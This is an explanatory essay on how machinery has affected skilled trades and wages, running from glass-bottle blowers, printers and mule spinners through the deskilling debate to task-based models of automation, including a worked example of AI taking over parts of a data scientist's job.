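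The union tried to spread the remaining work over three shifts and reduce the number of apprentices. It also welcomed better semi-automatic machines, on which its members still worked. In 1909, 1912 and 1914 it accepted cuts in piece rates on bottles that the Owens machine was making, mainly because it feared employers would otherwise abandon their agreements. Barnett found that the cuts kept some men employed a little longer but did not save the work.

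Between 1905 and 1924, yearly bottle output rose from about 12 million gross to 18 million, while the number of skilled blowers and semi-automatic machine operators fell from 10,000 to about 1,300. Another 1,500 people tended automatic machines. A blower earned about $7 a day in 1924, about the same as in 1907, although union wage rates in general had more than doubled. Prohibition made matters worse after 1920 by cutting bottle production by about a quarter.

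The Owens machine took more than a decade to be able to make every important kind of bottle, but the delay helped the trade less than it might have. Men who specialized in beer bottles often could not make medicine bottles well enough, and some would not move for work. Factories also kept taking apprentices, who received half the piece rate and after a year produced nearly as much as trained men. Many who entered the trade between 1908 and 1912 later had to leave it. A slow change protects a trade only if fewer people enter it or those already in it can move to work the machine cannot yet do.

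### What made the difference

Barnett's findings for the four machines are easiest to compare side by side.

| Trade and machine | Hand workers matched by one machine worker | Value of craft skill at the machine | Jobs for skilled workers | Pay of those who remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printers, Linotype | 4 | High | Fell briefly, then grew | Similar daily pay for a shorter day |
| Blowers, semi-automatic machine | 4 | Moderate | Grew | Rose |
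| Stonecutters, planer | 8 | Moderate | Fell by about half | Rose almost as fast as granite cutters' |
| Blowers, Owens machine | 18 | Almost none | Fell from 10,000 to 4,000 by 1917 | Fell behind other trades |

Higher sales helped, but they could not make up for the jobs lost to a machine that saved as much labor as the Owens. Bottle production roughly doubled between 1905 and 1917, while the number of skilled workers fell by more than half. Barnett gives a general reason to doubt that cheaper goods will restore the jobs, which is that a machine cuts the labor cost of each item by a larger percentage than it can cut the price, because the buyer still pays for materials and for the machine. If labor is half the cost of a product and a machine lets one worker do the work of four, the price can fall by at most three-eighths, but sales must quadruple to keep everyone employed.

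Whether the old skill was still useful mattered at least as much. Printers' skill gave them first claim on the new jobs and gave employers a reason to pay them well. A union could strengthen that claim and ease the change by helping members learn the machine, but it could not make a glassblower's training valuable at the Owens machine. All these trades already had unions, so organization alone cannot explain why their results differed, and the comparison cannot show how a trade without a union would have fared.

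### Mule spinners

The cotton spinners of Lancashire kept their position much longer than one would expect from the machine they used. On Crompton's mule, a moving carriage stretched and twisted the yarn, and the spinner then pushed the carriage back while guiding the thread onto spindles. This took strength and skill. The Manchester engineer Richard Roberts patented a self-acting mule in 1825 and improved it in 1830. His machine returned the carriage and wound the yarn by power. Mill owners had encouraged him because they wanted to depend less on spinners who went on strike.

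In most of Lancashire, employers kept adult men on the new mules, though they might have been expected to hire cheaper workers. These men, now called minders, remained among the better-paid workers in the mills. Each minder had assistants called piecers, usually boys and young men, who joined broken threads. Employers paid each minder by the amount of yarn produced, and he paid the piecers out of his earnings.

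The economic historian William Lazonick argued in 1979 that the self-acting mule had removed much of the spinner's old skill, but that employers still found the minder who ran it useful because he recruited and supervised the piecers. Unions later defended this arrangement. Agreed piece-rate lists, mainly those of Bolton and Oldham, made it harder for one mill to undercut another. Mary Freifeld replied in 1986 that the minder still needed a great deal of skill, because he had to keep adjusting the machine to wind the yarn properly.

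Skill and supervision probably both mattered. Spinners' unions were short-lived before 1850 and had little lasting influence on wages, so they cannot fully explain why minders kept their place when the machine first spread. Skill alone does not explain their high pay either, because senior piecers learned the work beside them and there were more piecers than openings for minders. Unions probably made permanent an arrangement that employers already had some reason to keep.

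A second machine, the ring frame, later threatened the minders. It spun and wound yarn continuously, and mills usually employed women to tend it. Lancashire adopted it slowly. One explanation is that Britain's institutions were inflexible, a view that Procter and Toms (2000), in *Growth, Profits and Technological Choice*, trace to Lazonick and his colleague Bernard Elbaum. *New Answers To Old Questions*, a study of the years 1880 to 1913, instead finds that demand mattered most. Lancashire made far more fine yarn than other countries, and mules spun fine yarn better than ring frames did. Lancashire also exported much yarn, a trade that suited the mule. If that is right, the minders owed part of their long success to what customers wanted to buy.

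### The law and the vote

Britain's handloom weavers and croppers faced mechanization under much harsher laws than the American printers did. The Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 made it a crime for workers to join together to raise wages or shorten hours. Under the 1800 act, magistrates could jail offenders for up to three months without a jury. Employers' combinations were illegal too, but Acemoglu and Johnson write that the government did not enforce the law against them. Factory owners in the same area agreed not to hire workers who had quit one another's mills, much as the calico printers' employers had in Basel.

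Fewer than 10 percent of British men could vote before 1832, and most weavers and croppers were not among them. The weavers petitioned for a minimum wage, which the House of Commons rejected in 1808. The croppers wanted Parliament to enforce old laws restricting machinery in the woolen trade, but Parliament repealed those laws in 1809. In 1812 it made breaking stocking frames punishable by death.

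Parliament repealed the Combination Acts in 1824. A law passed the next year let workers bargain over wages and hours but imposed broad penalties for intimidating or obstructing others. The change came too late for the weavers, whose pay kept falling. Even a lawful union would have struggled to hold up rates in a trade that was easy to learn and scattered among thousands of homes. The better-organized croppers had more to gain from legal bargaining, but the shearing frame needed so little of their skill that a lawful union might have won them time or compensation without saving most of their jobs.

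American printers could meet openly, hold national conventions and sign agreements with publishers. But courts often restricted strikes, and employers had no general legal duty to bargain until 1935. Publishers bargained anyway, partly because they wanted the printers' skill.

### The end of the printers' control

The Linotype remained a mainstay of newspaper printing until the 1970s and 1980s. According to the article *Linotype machine*, phototypesetting, which forms letters photographically, and then digital typesetting largely replaced it. Computers could now space the lines and divide words, so a reporter could type a story and send it to the page without a printer retyping it. Newspapers already employed many people who could type, so the knowledge that had made compositors valuable at the Linotype no longer gave them much advantage.

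In 1974, the New York printers' union used its remaining power to negotiate lifetime job guarantees for the regular printers at the *New York Times* and the *Daily News*. In return, it agreed to let the papers automate typesetting. The *Times* produced its last edition set on Linotypes in July 1978. The agreement did not preserve the craft for a new generation.

London's print unions kept control of typesetting at the national newspapers for longer. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved production of its four national papers to a new plant at Wapping, in east London. More than 5,000 workers went on strike, and the company dismissed them. Most of its journalists went to Wapping and typed their stories directly into computers, while members of the electricians' union helped run the plant. Laws passed earlier in the 1980s had restricted picketing and sympathy strikes, and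 the courts seized the funds of the largest print union. When the strike ended about a year later, the dismissed workers received compensation but did not get their jobs back.

The printers' rule of 1889 lasted about 85 years, until the New York agreement, but for most of that time publishers needed what printers knew. Computers began to enter newspaper typesetting in the 1960s. Organization therefore protected the printers for perhaps ten to twenty years after their skill started to become less scarce, a rough estimate based on two cities. That was long enough for some printers to retire but too short for a young one to complete a career. The New York printers got better terms by settling while the publishers still needed their consent.

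## Does machinery lower or raise the skill that work requires?

Machinery has done both, sometimes within a single trade. Semi-automatic bottle machines still used part of a glassblower's skill, while the Owens machine, introduced a few years later, used almost none. Historians and economists mostly agree about cases like these, but since the 1970s they have argued about whether employers usually choose methods that need less skill (deskilling) and whether such losses outweigh the gains in skill elsewhere (upskilling).

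### Babbage's principle

The oldest deskilling argument is about dividing up work, with or without machines. In 1776 Adam Smith praised the division of labor in pin-making because workers who repeated one step became quicker, wasted no time changing tasks and were more likely to invent a machine. Charles Babbage, who admired de Prony's calculating workshop, thought Smith had missed the main advantage. In his 1832 book on manufactures, he pointed out that an employer who splits a job can hire only the skill each step needs. A worker who makes the whole pin must be able to do the hardest step, and the employer pays for that ability even during the easy ones.

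Babbage gave figures for making a pound of pins, which contained 5,546 pins. Four men, four women and two children shared the work. Their daily wages ranged from 4½ pence for a boy to 6 shillings (72 pence) for the man who whitened the pins with tin. The last column below shows the labor cost if that man did every step himself, as fast as the specialists, for his wage of about 6 pence an hour.

| Step | Hours of work | Cost when divided (pence) | Cost if the best-paid man did it all (pence) |
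|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing the wire | 0.36 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Straightening it | 0.60 | 0.4 | 3.6 |
| Pointing | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Making the heads | 0.08 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Fixing on the heads | 4.00 | 5.0 | 24.0 |
| Whitening | 0.21 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Packing in paper | 2.13 | 3.2 | 12.8 |
| Total | 7.69 | 12.9 | 46.1 |

Dividing the work cuts the wage bill by 72 percent without anyone working faster or buying a machine. More than half of the saving comes from attaching the heads, which women did for 15 pence a day. Dividing the work also weakens the workers' position, because a person who learns only one step can train quickly. Babbage therefore expected more parents to put their children to such work and wages to fall.

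In *Will the Real Bosses Please Stand Up*, Berg (1988) finds the same reasoning in eighteenth-century writers. In the 1760s the clergyman Josiah Tucker described a Birmingham button-stamper who earned 14 to 18 pence a day. A child paid a penny or two placed and removed the buttons, which let the man stamp at least twice as many.

Berg also cautions against treating wages as a measure of skill, because women's and children's labor was cheap for historical reasons and employers valued their dexterity without paying extra for it. One overseer in a nineteenth-century Birmingham press shop complained that girls who started at nine were less nimble than those who started at seven. Some of the saving in Babbage's table therefore came from underpaying women rather than from needing less skill. Babbage noted that a skillful worker, with great exertion, could fix 20,000 heads a day, compared with the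 usual 10,000 to 15,000.

### Separating planning from doing

Harry Braverman, who trained as a coppersmith, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that Babbage's principle came to govern nearly all work under capitalism. He thought Frederick Winslow Taylor had turned it into a system. Managers first gathered workers' knowledge, then moved the planning into a separate office and sent each worker detailed instructions. Braverman called this the separation of conception from execution.

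Taylor told a congressional committee that bricklayers had surely thought of all the improved methods of his associate Frank Gilbreth many times in the past 4,000 years. But he said workers had no interest in using a method that would put their workmates out of a job, so management had to develop the science. He also wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men of "smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines.

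Braverman extended the argument to offices. A bookkeeper with a few assistants once followed an order from the customer's letter to the final account. In a large office, separate clerks opened the mail, checked credit, typed the invoice, worked out the discount and posted the result. Braverman thought this work was easier to divide than factory work, because paper is easy to move and managers can check figures against one another. By the 1960s, specialists at an insurance company allowed about 14 seconds to punch 50 characters into a data card, and timed 31 other motions such as picking up a pencil and opening a drawer. Braverman concluded that most clerks now did manual work. He saw early signs of similar changes among engineers and accountants, but did not expect their work to change as much as clerks' work had any time soon.

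Braverman accepted that production as a whole used more scientific knowledge than before, but he objected that managers and engineers had the knowledge and most workers did not. To show how an average can hide such a gap, he wrote that a man with one foot in a fire and the other in ice water would be comfortable on average. People often wrongly summarize the book as a claim that average skill was falling.

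Braverman was most convincing on official statistics. In the 1930s the census official Alba Edwards moved laborers who worked with machines into a new group called operatives, which people took to mean "semi-skilled". Truck drivers therefore ranked above men who drove teams of horses, although driving a team takes at least as much skill. At one car company, 65 percent of final assembly workers had learned their jobs in under a month. The growth in semi-skilled work was thus partly due to relabeling. But the census categories cannot prove that skill fell, either, and Braverman had to rely heavily on what managers said they wanted, which is not always what they get.

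### Was the motive control?

The economist Stephen Marglin thought employers divided work to gain power over it, not to make it more efficient. In a 1974 article he argued that merchants first gave out materials to people working at home and had each do only part of the job, and that factory owners later brought them under one roof. In his view, both changes were meant to make the capitalist indispensable and so let him keep a larger share. Neither, he thought, produced more from the same labor and materials. He argued that workers could save the time lost in changing tasks without specializing for life, by doing one step for several days before moving on to the next. Tinel (2013), in *Why and how do capitalists divide labor?*, describes Marglin's argument as a "divide and conquer" hypothesis, in which employers' monopoly of knowledge about production plays a major part. In a passage quoted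 in the blog post *What do bosses do?* (2011), Marglin wrote that power had also shaped the organization of work in the Soviet Union.

One objection is that workers could have set up on their own and undersold a boss who contributed nothing. Marglin answered that merchants controlled the buying of materials and the selling of goods, and kept workers in debt. The historian David Landes replied that specialization did lower costs, partly for Babbage's reason, and that repeated motions gave people ideas for how to build machines.

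Berg finds both accounts too simple. Where workers were scarce, as in the West Riding of Yorkshire, independent artisans lasted well into the nineteenth century. In the East Midlands, where workers were plentiful, merchants exploited framework knitters under a similar system. Her evidence suggests that bargaining power affected who gained from the division of labor more than whether it saved money.

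The historian David Noble looked for the same motive in the design of machine tools, which cut metal parts. According to notes on his essay *Social Choice in Machine Design*, General Electric developed a way to automate these tools in 1946–47 by recording a skilled machinist's movements and playing them back. The alternative, numerical control, started from a mathematical description of the part, which programmers converted into commands for the tool. The US Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology worked on it from 1949 to 1959, and the military spent $62 million on development. The early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms, partly because the designers had underestimated how much machinists knew.

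Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that numerical control won out over record-playback, in which a machine repeated a machinist's recorded movements, partly because it moved decisions from the shop floor to the office. The Air Force also wanted complex aircraft parts that a machinist could hardly cut by hand even once, so there would have been no movements to record.

Kuttner and Fallows questioned Noble's wider conclusion in the *New York Review of Books*. B. Kuttner, who ran a tool and die company in Michigan, agreed that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting, but wrote that these firms had fewer than 10 percent of the machines in use and that numerical control raised the level of skill in small workshops. The journalist James Fallows admired Noble's history of the machines but was not persuaded that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner had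 a business interest in the technology, but Noble himself described a Norwegian weapons factory where machinists edited the programs. This supports Kuttner's point that workers using the same machine can either keep the planning or lose it.

### Three replies from sociologists

Kenneth Spenner replied with a point about measurement. The skill of a workforce can change because jobs change or because people move between jobs, and the two effects can go in opposite directions. Suppose 50 craft workers have jobs rated 8 out of 10 for skill and 50 laborers have jobs rated 2, for an average of 5. If a machine lowers the craft jobs to 6 while 30 laborers move into office jobs also rated 6, the average rises to 5.2 even though every craft job now requires less skill.

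Spenner also separated the complexity of a job from the worker's freedom to decide how to do it, since one can fall without the other. In a 1979 study, he compared descriptions of the same occupations in the 1965 and 1977 editions of a US government handbook and found little change in skill or, if anything, a slight rise. This counts against rapid deskilling, but the comparison covers only twelve years, and the handbook's editors had kept many old ratings without studying the jobs again.

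In the late 1980s, Paul Attewell argued that writers on deskilling romanticized craft work. They tended to compare modern factory and office workers with the best craftsmen of the past, when most people had been farmhands, servants and laborers. They also relied on case studies of trades that a machine had ruined, which are poor evidence of how common that outcome was. Attewell later pointed out that people overlook skills that nearly everyone around them has. This point can support either side of the debate, because the skills of women fixing pinheads and of people who drive trucks are both easy to overlook.

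John Bellamy Foster defended Braverman in an introduction to the book's 1998 edition. He argued that the critics' examples of new skills did not disprove a general tendency that affected most workers. He cited a study by Erik Olin Wright and Joachim Singelmann showing that jobs that gave workers little control over their work had expanded during the 1960s. But Wright and Bill Martin reported in 1987 that this trend had reversed in the 1970s.

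Michael Burawoy asked instead why workers cooperated at all. He spent ten months in 1974 and 1975 running machines in a Chicago-area engine plant and described the work in *Manufacturing Consent* (1979). Operators treated their piece-rate targets as a game they called "making out". They decided which jobs were worth the effort, did favors for the men who brought them tools and materials, and usually kept their output below about 140 percent of the standard so that managers would not raise the standard. The game left them some choices, and playing it made profits for the company. If managers can get hard work this way, they do not need to take every decision away from workers.

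Foster answered that Braverman had deliberately left workers' attitudes out of his book, and had already dismissed many participation schemes as a choice among options that management had fixed in advance. This is a fair defense of the book's aims, but it does not answer Burawoy's point that management can control workers through the discretion they keep. Burawoy's evidence came from one unionized plant, though, and a weaker workforce might have had less discretion.

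### Technology and schooling

Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz made the main economic case that machinery raises the skill work requires. According to Schneider and Vipond's summary in *The Past and Future of Work* (2023), Goldin and Katz argued in a 1998 paper that early factories may have lowered skill requirements, but American manufacturing between 1909 and 1929 did not. They found that industries with more capital and purchased electricity per worker generally paid production workers more and employed better-educated ones. They called this technology-skill complementarity, meaning that new equipment made skilled workers more valuable instead of replacing them.

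They attributed the change to the kind of machinery. The early factory had replaced craftsmen with machines and less skilled operatives. Electric motors and continuous production, as in oil refining, replaced many of the laborers who hauled materials and created work for people who could read instructions and maintain equipment. The evidence is a correlation across industries, so better-educated workers may also have gone to industries that paid well for other reasons.

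In *The Race Between Education and Technology* (2008), Goldin and Katz applied the idea to a century of American wages. Their model can be written as:

log(college pay ÷ high-school pay) = (1/σ) × [D − log(college workers ÷ high-school workers)]

In Goldin and Katz's *The Race between Education and Technology*, technology raises the relative demand for college graduates and education raises their supply. Goldin and Katz put the elasticity of substitution between college and high-school workers, which measures how easily employers can substitute one group for the other, at about 1.6. At that value, a 10 percent rise in the number of college workers relative to high-school workers lowers their relative pay by about 6 percent if relative demand stays the same. High-school graduates went from about 9 percent of 18-year-olds in 1910 to about half in 1940, and the pay advantage of educated workers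 shrank. After 1980, the supply of college graduates grew more slowly than demand, and the advantage widened again.

Economists infer D, the relative demand for graduates, from graduates' relative pay and numbers because they cannot observe it directly. They can therefore mistake the effects of weaker unions or a lower minimum wage for those of technology that favors graduates. Braverman would also have objected to using schooling as a measure of skill, because employers can require diplomas for jobs that do not need them. The race model explains the pay of educated workers well, but it cannot show whether a typical job became harder to do.

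### Counting operations and occupations

A government survey examined the work more directly. In 1894 Congress asked for a comparison of hand and machine production, and the Department of Labor published *Hand and Machine Labor* in 1899. For hundreds of products, investigators listed each operation under both methods, with the workers, hours, pay and source of power. By hand, two men made 100 pairs of cheap boots in 83 operations and about 1,437 hours. In a factory, 113 people made the same number in 122 operations and about 154 hours. The factory had nearly as many workers as operations, the kind of division of labor Babbage described.

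The economic historians Jeremy Atack, Robert Margo and Paul Rhode digitized the survey and matched hand operations with their machine equivalents. Producers in the machine group had mechanized only about half their operations. Powered machinery accounted for a quarter to a third of their productivity advantage over hand producers, and much of the rest seems to have come from finer division of labor and larger-scale production. Skilled craft workers did a smaller share of the work than under the hand method.

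This is good evidence that production work came to require less skill, and that reorganization was a large part of the reason. However, the investigators chose which establishments to study instead of drawing a random sample, and the hand records were often decades older than the machine ones. The survey also covers only goods made both by hand and by machine, so it leaves out entirely new products and the jobs they created.

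Katz and Margo (2014) used census data to track occupations from 1850 to 1910. Within manufacturing, skilled craft workers fell from roughly two-fifths of the workforce to less than a quarter. The share of operatives and laborers rose, while managers, clerks and other white-collar staff grew from a few percent to more than a tenth. Manufacturing employment therefore shifted from the middle of the skill range toward both ends.

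Across the economy as a whole, by contrast, craft workers kept a fairly steady share of all jobs, while white-collar work expanded and low-skill work shrank, largely because people were leaving farms. Deskilling inside factories thus coincided with upskilling across the country. But the move from farm to office probably raised skill by less than the job categories suggest, because the census counted hired farm workers as laborers, although many could plow, mend fences, look after animals and repair machinery. Braverman had noticed this problem in similar statistics.

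### Job polarization after 1980

After about 1980, high-paid and low-paid occupations grew across whole economies while those in the middle declined, a pattern economists call job polarization. Autor calculates that office, sales, production and machine-operating jobs fell from 60 percent of American employment in 1979 to 46 percent in 2012. Maarten Goos, Alan Manning and Anna Salomons found that the share of employment in middle-paying occupations fell in all 16 western European countries they studied between 1993 and 2010, by about nine percentage points on average.

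The usual explanation is that computers could take over routine tasks, such as filing and bookkeeping, because programmers could write down the steps. Programmers could not write down the steps for much professional work, or for cleaning a room or caring for a patient. Patents suggest a similar shift. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2021), in *Technology-Skill Complementarity and Labor Displacement*, found that major inventions before 1980 were mostly related to manual tasks, while later ones became relatively more related to cognitive tasks. Work that depends on dealing with people had little exposure to these inventions in either period.

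Polarization resembles Braverman's prediction that skill would gather at the top, but it describes changes in the number of jobs, which can happen without any one job becoming simpler. A secretary who no longer types may spend more time organizing events, so her job can require more skill even as the number of secretaries falls. The pattern also depends on how economists group workers. When Jennifer Hunt and Ryan Nunn grouped Americans by their own hourly wages instead of their occupation's average wage, they found little sign of polarization. Middle-wage occupations include many well-paid and badly paid people, so these occupations can shrink without a decline in the number of middle-paid workers.

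### Whose skill?

Much of the dispute comes from measuring different things, as the change from sailing ships to steamships illustrates. Schneider and Vipond describe a study of seamen's wages by Chin and colleagues. Handling sails took as much skill as ever, but steamships needed little of it. Less skilled workers replaced able-bodied seamen, so the typical job below the officers needed less training, and sailmakers also lost work. Yet steamships needed engineers, and the average wage on board was 40 percent higher than on sailing ships. Whether this counts as deskilling or upskilling depends on whether one looks at seamen or at the whole crew.

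Braverman wrote mainly about jobs and trades, while Goldin and Katz measured the pay and schooling of whole workforces, so the evidence on both sides can be correct. A similar distinction appears in Taylor's defense of his system. He argued that a laborer guided by a planning office could do much of a machinist's work and earn more than before. The job would require less skill than it used to, but the laborer would gain skill by doing it.

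A rise in the skill of the workforce does not help workers who cannot move into the new jobs. Schneider and Vipond report that mechanization in British bootmaking destroyed about 150,000 jobs and created about 142,000, but that the old bootmakers did not move into the new ones. Kogan and colleagues built a model in which new technology raises the pay of skilled workers as a group while making some people's skills obsolete. Workers whose skills remain useful gain because the technology makes them more productive and because fewer people now have those skills. Displaced workers compete for less skilled work and push down wages there too. In line with the model, a fairly large rise in exposure to new technology increased the average worker's chance of a severe fall in earnings growth by 0.4 percentage points. For the best-paid 5 percent within each occupation and industry, the increase was 1.3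 points.

Better measurement would not settle the whole argument. People disagree about whether deciding how to do one's work is part of skill or a separate good. If it is part of skill, a programmer or a nurse who follows more complicated instructions than before may still have lost skill. The dispute over employers' motives is harder to settle. A worker with a narrower skill is usually both cheaper to hire and easier to replace, so an employer who wants only to save money and one who wants control will often make the same choice. Telling these motives apart would require cases in which employers knowingly paid more for a method that gave workers less say. Numerical control came close, but the Air Force paid for much of its development, so it shows little about how much private employers would have spent on control.

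## How does task-based economics decide who gains and who loses?

Task-based economics traces a machine's effect on pay to the tasks it takes over. Goldin and Katz's account of the race between education and technology explains the pay of college graduates as a group, but one occupation can still gain while another with similar workers and computers loses. The standard task model is based on how many tasks workers lose and gain. A newer model by Autor and Thompson also includes how difficult those tasks are.

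### The standard task model

In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane divided work into tasks and considered which tasks a computer could do. They argued that computers replaced people in routine tasks but made people more productive in tasks that required judgment. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo later built this idea into a model of the whole economy.

In task-based models, firms produce goods by completing many tasks, and they assign each task to a worker or a machine, whichever is cheaper. Suppose a clerk earns $30 an hour and checks ten invoices an hour. Each check costs the firm $3, so it will switch to software once the software costs less than $3 per invoice.

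The switch affects pay in two opposite ways. Workers have fewer tasks to do, which lowers the demand for their labor (the displacement effect). But the firm's product becomes cheaper, so customers can buy more of it or spend the savings on something else. Either way, this raises the demand for labor in the tasks that people still do (the productivity effect).

The productivity effect depends on how much money the automation saves. Suppose a firm spends $10 of every $100 on checking invoices. Software that does the job for $9.50 displaces as many clerks as software that does it for $2, but it saves only 50 cents instead of $8. Economists call the $9.50 kind "so-so" automation, because workers bear the full displacement and get little in return.

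New tasks counteract automation by giving workers a larger share of all tasks. For example, when offices began to install computer networks, electricians had to learn to plan and maintain them.

A simple identity shows how these effects combine:

average wage = labor share × output per worker

By definition, the average wage is output per worker times the labor share, which is total pay divided by total output. Suppose output per worker is $100,000 and the labor share is 0.60, so the average wage is $60,000. If automation raises output per worker by 10 percent, to $110,000, but lowers the labor share to 0.50, the average wage falls about 8 percent, to $55,000. Output per worker would have to rise by 20 percent, to $120,000, to keep the average wage at $60,000.

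The actual fall in the American labor share has been smaller, from 58 percent of national income in 1981 to 52 percent in 2016, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). Output per worker had to rise about 12 percent to keep average pay from falling, and it rose several times that much, so average pay went up. In manufacturing, the labor share fell from 74 to 46 percent, so output per worker had to rise 61 percent to keep average pay from falling.

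Averages can hide large losses for some workers. In the model, people who lose their tasks compete for other work and lower pay there too. In *Tasks Automation and the Rise in US Wage Inequality*, Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute 50 to 70 percent of the changes in the American wage structure over four decades to relative wage declines among groups that specialized in routine tasks in rapidly automating industries.

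The American labor share rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, and rich countries have higher labor shares than poor ones despite using more machines. If automation lowers the labor share, something else must have offset two centuries of it. Acemoglu and colleagues think new tasks are the main reason. About six in ten Americans in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices, where machines were also taking over old work. After 1980 it shifted toward professional, technical and managerial jobs, which were harder for a displaced machine operator or typist to enter.

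### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers took over much of it in both jobs. The standard model would predict similar results for both groups. The figures below come from Autor and Thompson's *Expertise*, with pay adjusted for inflation.

| | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks, number | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
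| Accounting clerks, hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks, number | 538,000 | 1.48 million | +175% |
| Inventory clerks, hourly pay | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the tasks that remained in each job. Software took over accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that required more knowledge. It took over inventory clerks' pricing and record-keeping, the difficult part of their job, and left them counting, weighing and stocking shelves. More people could then do inventory work, and competition among them held down its pay.

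The model behind this explanation ranks tasks by the expertise they require. A worker can do every task up to a certain level and none above it. Each job combines tasks from several levels, and a worker must be able to do all the tasks in it that machines do not. In the model, every job also includes some generic tasks, such as greeting customers, that anyone can do and machines never take over.

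Autor and Thompson model this with three numbers between 0 and 1: the difficulty of a job's hardest task (φ), the difficulty of the hardest task a worker can do (*e*), and the level automation has reached (*I*). A worker can enter the job if either *e* or *I* is at least φ. For example, if a job has φ = 0.6, a worker with *e* = 0.5 cannot enter it while *I* is 0.4. At that level, machines do the job's easier tasks, which makes the people already in it more productive and raises their pay. When *I* reaches 0.6, machines can also do the hardest task, so anyone can enter the job and its pay immediately drops to the unskilled wage.

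Automating a job's easy tasks raises its pay and keeps it open to few people, while automating its hardest tasks lowers its pay and lets more people do it. In the formal model, however, employment in a job that still needs expertise stays constant and falls only relative to jobs that have opened to more workers. The model alone therefore cannot explain why the number of accounting clerks fell by a third.

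The pay figures also track occupations rather than individual workers. Many accounting clerks in 2018 were probably better qualified than those in 1980, and a clerk who could do only simple bookkeeping may have lost her job instead of getting a 39 percent raise. Autor and Thompson could not confidently determine how much of the change in an occupation's pay came from changes in who did the work.

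### The test on 303 occupations

To test the model on 303 American occupations, Autor and Thompson measured expertise by vocabulary, so they did not have to judge each task themselves. People who share a specialty develop precise words for things that outsiders seldom discuss. "Elasticity" is a rare word that usually appears in economics, so it is a sign of expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it appears in law, medicine and journalism, so it is a weaker sign. The word frequencies came from 60,000 samples of school and college reading.

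Autor and Thompson applied the measure to government descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018. Their 2026 lecture slides, also titled *Expertise*, give some of the scores in standard deviations from the average. Guarding street crossings for schoolchildren scored −8.1, and monitoring aircraft arrivals and departures scored 4.2.

The measure understates the expertise in some high-status work, because people can describe difficult tasks in plain words. Managers' task lists include phrases such as "improve efficiency", and among managers, higher expertise scores went with somewhat lower pay. Dental assistants scored higher than computer scientists, who earned more than twice as much. Still, across all occupations, a score one standard deviation higher went with roughly 14 percent higher pay in 1980 and 17 percent in 2018, after accounting for workers' education.

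Autor and Thompson then used software that compares the meanings of sentences to find which tasks had disappeared from each occupation and which were new. File clerks, for example, had stopped operating keypunch machines and started entering data into computer systems. An increase of one standard deviation in a job's expertise predicted an 18 percent rise in pay. An increase of a tenth of a standard deviation predicted a 5 percent fall in employment over a decade. The number of tasks had a separate effect. A job with 10 percent more tasks had about 3 percent higher pay and 14 percent more workers, as the standard model would predict.

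These results fit the theory, but changes in expertise alone accounted for less than 4 percent of the differences among occupations in pay growth and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. Most changes in measured expertise were also small. In clerical work as a whole, expertise rose by about an eighth of a standard deviation over the period, enough to predict a pay rise of only about 2 percent. The two kinds of clerk illustrate the mechanism well, but few occupations changed as much because of it.

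Two-thirds of the tasks that disappeared between 1977 and 2018 were routine, compared with one-sixth of the new ones. To get closer to cause and effect, Autor and Thompson calculated how each occupation's average expertise would have changed if it had lost all its routine tasks from 1977. Relative pay rose in occupations predicted to gain expertise and fell in those predicted to lose it. The predicted effect on employment was clear only after they excluded four occupations, including telephone operators, whose workforces had collapsed.

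### A data scientist's task list

The model is easier to judge when applied to a whole profession, such as data science. In 2024 the United States had about 246,000 data scientists, with median pay of $113,000. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) divides the job into five steps. The difficulty ratings below, from 1 to 5, are invented for illustration.

| Step | Difficulty | If AI takes the easy steps | If AI takes the hardest step |
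|---|---|---|---|
| Define the business question | 4 | Person | Person |
| Find the data | 2 | AI | Person |
| Build the analysis | 5 | Person | AI |
| Draft the report | 2 | AI | Person |
| Present the findings | 3 | Person | Person |
| Average difficulty of what people do | 3.2 | 4.0 | 2.75 |

If AI finds the data and drafts the report, a data scientist can complete more analyses in a week, and nobody without her training can replace her, so her pay should rise. If AI builds the analysis instead, a business graduate who can't write the code may be able to do the rest of her job, and that competition would lower her pay. A measure of exposure that counts the tasks AI can do would rate her as more exposed in the first case, where AI does two of her tasks rather than one.

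The ratings also depend on the person. Autor and Thompson point out that basic coding is a minor chore for a senior software engineer but the main expertise of a junior one. A program that automates basic coding could therefore raise senior engineers' pay and lower beginners' pay.

### Rents

Some workers earn more than their skill alone would bring them, because of a license, a union contract or an employer that pays well to keep its staff. Economists call this extra pay a rent. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) argue in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* that firms are more likely to automate jobs that pay rents, because they compare the cost of a machine with the full wage, including the rent.

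Suppose an analyst earns $54 for each hour-long report but would earn and produce only $40 an hour elsewhere. Software can write the report for $45. The firm saves $9 by switching, but the economy loses $5 because it spends $45 on software to free up labor worth $40. If the analyst could agree to work for $44, she would keep the job and the economy would avoid the loss. In the model, pay is too rigid for this. Even when pay is flexible, a cut may not be enough to save the job. The glass-bottle blowers accepted lower piece rates and still lost most of their work to the Owens machine.

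Rents are hard to observe, so Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for signs of them in American data from 1980 to 2016. These included industries that pay more than others for similar workers, large drops in pay after people lose their jobs, and low quit rates, since few people leave a job that pays more than they could get elsewhere. They estimate that automation displaced workers from jobs that paid about 35 percent more than those workers could otherwise have earned. Lost rents made up about a fifth of the relative fall in pay among the groups most exposed to automation.

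They also estimate that the savings from automation raised productivity by 3 percent over the period, but 60 to 90 percent of this gain was lost because firms automated the wrong tasks. The estimated loss depends heavily on how much of high pay is rent. If a worker earns more because her skill is scarce, replacing her with a cheaper machine is not wasteful.

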